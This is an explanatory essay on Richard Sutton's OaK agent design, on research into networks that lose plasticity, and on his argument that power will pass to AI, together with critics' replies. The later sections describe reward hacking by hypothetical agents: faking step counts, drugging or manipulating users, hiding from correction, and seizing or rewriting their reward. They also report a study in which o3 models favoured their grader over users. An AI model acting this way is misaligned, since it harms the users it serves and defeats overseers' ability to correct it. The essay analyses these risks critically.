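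Sutton now writes the name OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping. According to the blogger galtay's summary of a 2025 talk by Sutton, the agent simultaneously invents new features of its situation, ranks them, sets itself the problem of bringing about each highly ranked one, learns an option that solves the problem, learns what the option leads to, and plans with the results. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a video of a baby playing with toys that he used to illustrate this. A baby that hears a toy make a sound may try to make it happen again. In OaK's terms, the sound is a feature, repeating it is the problem, and shaking the toy until it sounds is the option. Once the baby knows what shaking does, it can use that in a longer plan.

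No one has yet built OaK on a large scale. According to galtay, Sutton marked some of its steps as having lots of ideas but no specific proposal. At the MIT lecture he said that the main obstacle was reliable continual learning, in which an agent learns throughout its use with no separate training phase, and that "we don't have it yet".

Constantin reports that Oak Lab wants its agent to run on about 20 watts, as much as a human brain uses. The founders also want it to have a trillion parameters. Javed admitted to Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing the parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton replied that ten more years of Moore's law would bring a hundredfold improvement, so a design that needs 2,000 watts today would be efficient enough. His argument relies on the steady fall in the cost of computing that Brooks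 questioned.

### Networks that stop learning

The best evidence that current methods are unsuited to continual learning comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton. They tested whether a network that has already learned many things can still learn new ones, an ability they call plasticity. Losing plasticity is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old knowledge.

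In one experiment, researchers trained a network on a long series of tasks using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 images for training and 200 others for testing. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling scores would mean that the network was getting worse at learning. It scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

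In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first its earlier training gave it an advantage over a network that started afresh each time. The advantage had gone after 40 kinds, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's. In a third experiment, a standard reinforcement learning program controlled a simulated ant-like robot. The robot's walking improved for about 3 million time steps and then got much worse. After 20 million, it failed every time, although the task had not changed.

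Inside these networks, many units (the neuron-like elements) had become inactive or redundant. A network normally starts with random weights, and this variety seems to get used up as it learns. The remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a little new randomness all the time. Each unit has a usefulness score u, which the program updates at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing connections, so a unit scores low if it has little effect on the next layer. Periodically, the program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. The program doesn't replace new units for a period after they are added. In the second experiment, replacing one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates eliminated the loss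 of plasticity. The method also gave the best results on ImageNet.

Dohare and colleagues state in their abstract that only methods that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely, but their results are less clear-cut. L2 regularisation, an old technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and adds no randomness, kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. In the ant experiment, they reported results for continual backpropagation only in combination with L2 regularisation.

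Later work gives the remedy mixed support. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), a network trained in the ordinary way on a long series of changing tasks got steadily worse, and switching to continual backpropagation halfway through reversed the decline. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that the method generally did no better than the standard program on a set of simulated robot tasks, where the main difficulty seemed to be keeping old knowledge. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), Liu and Mou blended each task into the next and found much less loss of plasticity. They point out that real change is often gradual, as when "sick" came to mean "cool" while keeping its old sense, so tests that switch tasks abruptly may exaggerate the problem.

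None of this work used large language models, but Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied smaller models of the same general design in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at this, some after improving for a while. The smallest declined from the start, while one with 83 million parameters began to decline only after seven cycles. Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language cannot be the only cause.

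They estimate that the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. Ten times the parameters therefore delay the decline by a factor of about 6.7. The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot solve the problem. In practice it may postpone it for a long time. Extending their formula to a trillion parameters, over 3,000 times the size of their largest model and so little better than a guess, gives more than 500 trillion tokens.

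Forgetting may be the more urgent problem for Patel's proposal. Javed says that updating a whole model on one new example damages what it already knows, which is why Cursor, a maker of programming tools, updates one of its models on large batches of data from many users. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" if the network learns a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move. Javed thinks this would require training a new model from scratch, because the network must learn how to learn along with everything else. If he is right, today's models are the wrong starting point for a technical reason that has little to do with their training on human text. He does not object to pretraining itself and told Sequoia Capital, "We can do as much pre-training as we want."

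### Discovery

Sutton made a different argument in a May 2026 speech, "AI Creativity and Discovery". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he divided discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system has to produce different possibilities, test them and keep the ones that work, as evolution and reinforcement learning both do. A model that has only learned from examples can produce variations, but it can't tell which of the new ones are good, so it doesn't retain the valuable ideas it produces.

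Sutton named AlphaZero, AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, among the existing systems that make true discoveries. A chess program can detect whether it has won, Lean can check a proof, and a programming agent can run its code to check whether the tests pass. Claude Code is the most relevant example here because it is a large language model with tools.

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, objected that Sutton defines language models too narrowly. His objection to the definition is fair, because most leading models have had reinforcement learning after pretraining, and many can run programs and read the results. The Decoder notes that Sutton aimed his criticism at "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output as it runs. His argument then holds for pretraining alone and has little bearing on the systems that AI companies now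 sell, except in what they retain. When Claude Code writes a program that works, the program remains, but the model learns nothing lasting from its success unless Anthropic trains it again.

### Mathematics and the empirical sciences

Mathematics is a good test of whether systems that start from human work can go beyond it. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof was the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and that it did better than programs that relied more on human data. They add that it proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. The program's own attempts supplied what Sutton's speech calls variation, and Lean supplied the evaluation. The program started with human proofs, which were a tiny share of what it learned from and evidently did not limit it.

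In their 2025 interview, Patel pointed out to Sutton that language models given further training by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and asked why the same approach could not extend to other subjects. These models fit Sutton's emphasis on evaluation, since their training rewarded them for solving problems. But they also weaken his claim that starting from human knowledge always turns out badly, because they started from human text.

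Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it resembles planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. He granted that a system for mathematics can have the goal of finding the proof. The following year he told Sequoia Capital that AI still had no real example of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it, then conceded that there was probably an odd counterexample. His distinction between mathematics and the physical world is reasonable, but it narrows his prediction because it leaves much intellectual work to the kind of system he expects to fail.

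The empirical sciences should be a better test. In his speech on discovery, Sutton also counted AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, among the systems capable of true discovery. A protein's structure is a fact about the physical world, so his exception for mathematics does not cover this example. But AlphaFold is a specialised program, not a language model, so its success is little evidence for or against Patel's proposal.

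The Decoder calls it an open question how far language models with added means of evaluation can go beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests. In much of science, testing is also slow. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug needs real-world trials even if AI helped design it. A clear case against Sutton would be a language model that chose its own experiments, learned from the results and discovered something that was not in its training data.

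## Sutton's case for succession by AI and the replies

Sutton expects machines that learn from experience to become more capable than people and eventually more powerful. He uses the word "succession" for the passing of power and resources from present-day humans to AI systems or to humans who have augmented themselves with technology. He thinks succession is inevitable and that people should welcome it. He held much of this view before he wrote "The Bitter Lesson", and since 2023 he has argued for it regularly in public talks.

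### Slavery and shared power

Sutton's slides for the Future of Life Institute end with sharing power, which he calls the hard problem. He defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody coerced them. He writes that slavery is morally wrong and also fails in the long run because it makes the two sides enemies, so "if we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries."

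Sutton proposes that AIs compete and cooperate with us much as other people do, under social, legal and political arrangements that we would have to set up. He accepts that "conventional humans will be less important". He advises us to lose our sense of entitlement and include AIs in our circle of empathy.

This is a good argument against controlling an AI by force when it wants something else. It bears less on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue goals that people intend and would endorse. By Sutton's definition, an AI that wanted to help people would not be a slave. Creating a being with that wish may be wrong for other reasons, but the history of slavery is a poor guide to them, because no slave owner could choose what a slave wanted.

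Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, is one of Sutton's sharpest critics but agrees with him about using force against AI. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) says that building AIs with dangerous motives and unplugging them if they misbehave is a bad plan, because it would set people against ever more competent and hostile agents.

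In 2023 Sutton made the argument at a conference in Toronto. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best and asked who should decide an AI's goals. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so alignment between people and AIs need not be perfect either. He did not want every AI to have the freedom to have different goals, and gave self-driving vehicles as an exception, but he thought some AIs might be more like citizens than tools.

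That July he also spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. His Alberta Plan is purely a research programme, though a post on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, wrongly describes it as a scheme for transferring power to AI.

Sutton's later talks are more political. In Singapore in June 2025, he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control" (NUS News, *Experience beats knowledge*, 2025). He fears that central authorities would abuse their power or slow everything down. He would rather make cooperation natural for AIs by changing the world they live in than by changing the AIs themselves.

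Three months later, again in Shanghai, he said that fear of AI is exaggerated and is stoked by people and organisations that benefit from it. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that he also proposed "decentralized cooperation" instead of a common purpose. He made the same case at the University of California, Los Angeles, in February 2026. In the abstract of that talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he writes that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid centralised control based on fear.

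People achieve a great deal without anyone in charge, as Sutton says, but courts and police can usually intervene, and no individual is strong enough to ignore everybody else. Byrnes points out that working adults could band together and take everything their frail, retired parents own. They don't, because they care about their parents. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit will stop when it no longer benefits, so rewarding cooperation protects the weak only while they have something to offer or some way to retaliate.

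### The four steps

Sutton set out his case that succession is inevitable in his September 2025 interview with Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level and will reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
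4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton said that all four "seem clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed. Sutton had been more cautious in his slides, where he said human-level AI was not inevitable, because we might destroy ourselves first, and put its probability at about 90%. Small doubts add up. If the last three claims each had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance of all three being true would be about 73%, which would make succession likely but well short of inevitable.

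No world authority exists, but countries can agree to restrain a technology without one, as they did when they phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI would be harder to restrain because, as Sutton points out in the slides, each step towards it is profitable and too many independent groups are involved. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but they maintain that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert it.

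*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) also starts from a world of competing groups. It lists the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, because competition could drive developers to deploy unsafe systems even though nobody benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues want to manage that pressure, whereas Sutton sees more danger in the central control that managing it might require.

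The claim that researchers will work out how intelligence works is easy to accept if it has no deadline. Sutton argues that people are biological machines and that somebody will eventually reverse-engineer them. In the slides he gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never arriving. His conclusion may not need this claim, because engineers can build powerful systems before they understand them. He told Patel he had been surprised by how well neural networks work on language.

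People who fear superintelligence generally share Sutton's view that AI will not stop at human level. He argues that designers can use materials evolution never had and try changes much faster. Bensinger and colleagues point to Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

The last step is doubtful, because power among people depends on wealth, weapons, law and organisation at least as much as on intelligence. At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Rifat reports that Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas's argument is weak, since humans have driven many other species extinct, often without meaning to.

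Byrnes replies to Sutton with the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have profited by trading with Native Americans but profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. The example shows that a large advantage in power can be enough for one side to dispossess the other, even when trade would be profitable. It isn't direct evidence for Sutton's fourth step, because the two sides did not differ in intelligence.

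Another objection is that an AI need not hold any power of its own. *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If that is right, the power would go to whoever owns the tools. Sutton's conclusion covers some versions of this future, because it includes succession to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". Defining succession so broadly makes his prediction more plausible but less informative.

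### Whether succession would be good

Many inevitable things are bad, so Sutton needs separate reasons for welcoming succession. He told Patel that it could have good, less good or bad outcomes, and that he was asking how we should feel about it. He was less guarded in Singapore, where he called the development of AI an "unalloyed good".

One of his reasons comes from the history of the universe, which he divides into four great stages in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. People, animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways. An AI would be a designed thing that can itself design. Sutton thinks we should be proud of bringing this about, and he put the idea into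 the title of his first large public talk after the Turing Award, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

But a later stage isn't necessarily a better one. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, complains that people who think this way treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone, yet assume that this role has some cosmic importance.

Sutton's account of design also fits badly with "The Bitter Lesson". People who followed that essay's advice would understand the learning algorithm but might know very little about the mind it produced, and in that respect they would be more like parents than engineers.

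Sutton compares AIs to children. He told Patel that we can choose to see them as offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or decide that they aren't us and be horrified. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button for turning a child off when it did something wrong.

Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since Nazis were human too and we would worry about handing power to a generation of them. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children whose lives they don't expect to control. Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel thought not, but said that people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Patel's argument is stronger, because Sutton's doubt would count equally against bringing up children well. But the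 comparison with children omits their innate drives. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives that make them care about others, and nobody knows how to give a reinforcement learning agent the same drives.

Sutton's remaining reason is that humanity's record is poor. He called the present situation "pretty bad" and said this makes him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to it. He said that most people already have little influence over nations or nuclear weapons, and that those who insist on one global future will end up fighting people who want another. He would rather people worked on their own lives and families.

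Earlier in the interview, Sutton imagined an AI sending out copies of itself to learn and then absorbing what they had found. He warned that the new material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that would warp the original mind. People who hand over power to an AI have the same reason to be careful, because that AI could also have hidden goals.

Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. That condition is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because if people can refuse it, it may not happen. He could mean that individuals should be free to stay out of succession even if it goes ahead, as some communities live without modern technology. But somebody would have to protect that choice from far more powerful neighbours, and his argument starts from the premise that no authority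 exists that could do so.

In the *Wall Street Journal* essay, Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He said there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." His answer was conditional, and he doesn't predict extinction. When an interviewer for Sequoia Capital asked in 2026 whether humans would become irrelevant, he said, "I don't think that's true at all."

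Byrnes thinks Sutton does not want people to die out but is mistaken. In his reading, Sutton believes people must either build superintelligence as fast as possible or live under a permanent world dictatorship that forbids it. Byrnes calls this "an outrageously false dichotomy", because people could also try to build a superintelligence that treats them well.

Sutton has some allies. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in a book that Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. He interviewed Sutton on the subject for The Trajectory's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024). The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who rejects such ideas, says that few people hold them but that those who do have great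 influence.

Resignation to AI succession may be more common than enthusiasm for it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He told Teslo he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and this one was better than everyone dying. He accepts something close to Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable, but not his view that we should welcome it.

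### The reward proposal

How well people would fare under powerful AIs depends heavily on the AIs' goals. Sutton and David Silver discuss this briefly in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", where they suggest basing an agent's reward on things that can be measured in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy use or heart rate. An agent that maximised only one of these would not serve every goal a user might have. They therefore propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and combines the measurements into a reward suited to the user's goal.

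Their example is a user who asks an agent to improve their fitness. In a simple version, the reward could be

r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × heart health

where each w is a weight that sets how much that measurement counts. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network changes the weights in response. Learning therefore happens on two levels. The agent learns to increase r, while the network learns to choose an r that pleases the user. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a great deal of independent learning this way, and to "identify and correct any misalignment".

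Byrnes accepts their forecast that powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning, but objects that an agent can maximise any reward of this kind in ways the user would hate. Suppose a wearable tracker counts the steps. An agent that coaches its user from 5,000 steps a day to 10,000 doubles that part of the reward. If it instead strapped the user's tracker to a paint shaker running at two shakes a second, the tracker would record about 173,000 steps a day. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which an agent increases the measured reward but defeats the reward's purpose.

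The user would complain, and the network would reduce w₁. The agent could then increase the recorded sleep by drugging the user. Changing the weights only moves the agent from one bad plan to another, and Byrnes compares the range of possible weights to a snake pit. Making the user's satisfaction part of the reward has the same flaw, because the agent can get good feedback by forcing or manipulating the user.

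Engineers routinely notice such failures, turn the agent off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for years and to produce impressive, profitable systems. But it stops working when an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. A user who is about to complain is an obstacle to a high reward, so the agent will prefer plans in which the user doesn't notice what is happening or can't intervene.

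Even a perfect reward might not be enough, because an agent judges its plans by its value function, a learned prediction of future reward that can be wrong in situations the agent has never encountered. The reward corrects the error only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward. Byrnes illustrates the difference between reward and value with people who refuse an addictive drug. They have learned to rate taking it as bad even though it would be highly rewarding, and some take medicine that blunts its effect, which in a sense edits their own reward function.

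Silver had addressed part of this on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. He discussed a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the whole world with them. Silver said that an AI whose overall goal was human well-being would detect people's distress as the paperclips piled up and change course. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes replies that an AI could also reduce signs of distress by altering the people who show them. Sutton responded on X to the essay, and Byrnes replied there.

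Byrnes's examples are thought experiments, and the worst of them assume an agent that can overpower its user. He thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, but that nobody has found it. One partial remedy is to reward an agent only for short-term results, so that it has no reason to scheme. Researchers at DeepMind have studied a method like this called MONA, but it would remove much of the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

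A reader commenting on the essay reasonably objected that an agent that fakes its results won't be very capable, so companies may have to solve specification gaming to make progress. Byrnes answered that a company could withhold the reward until it was sure of the result, for example until a billion dollars had arrived in its own account. The agent would then do useful work, without caring about anyone, until it could seize control of the reward.

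Byrnes is less worried about the large language models that Sutton wants to move beyond. He thinks they pick up much of people's ordinary decency from human writing, so he takes a chatbot's kindness largely at face value, though with less confidence as companies add more reinforcement learning. If he is right, the human data that Sutton considers a limitation has also made these models safer.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested part of this by examining whether a model aims at whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the person or program that scores the model's answers in training. The researchers trained each model on artificial documents saying that the grader wanted one thing and the model's users or developers wanted another. If the documents had said only that the grader liked a certain style of programming,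 a model might have adopted that style because it assumed its users liked it too.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3, a large language model, from different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This supports Byrnes's claim that reinforcement learning can pull a model away from what people want, even if the model was first trained on human text. But siding with a grader is far less extreme than drugging a user, and the result doesn't show how much safety training would have helped. o3 also wasn't the kind of agent Sutton has in mind, which would keep learning from rewards for as long as it ran.
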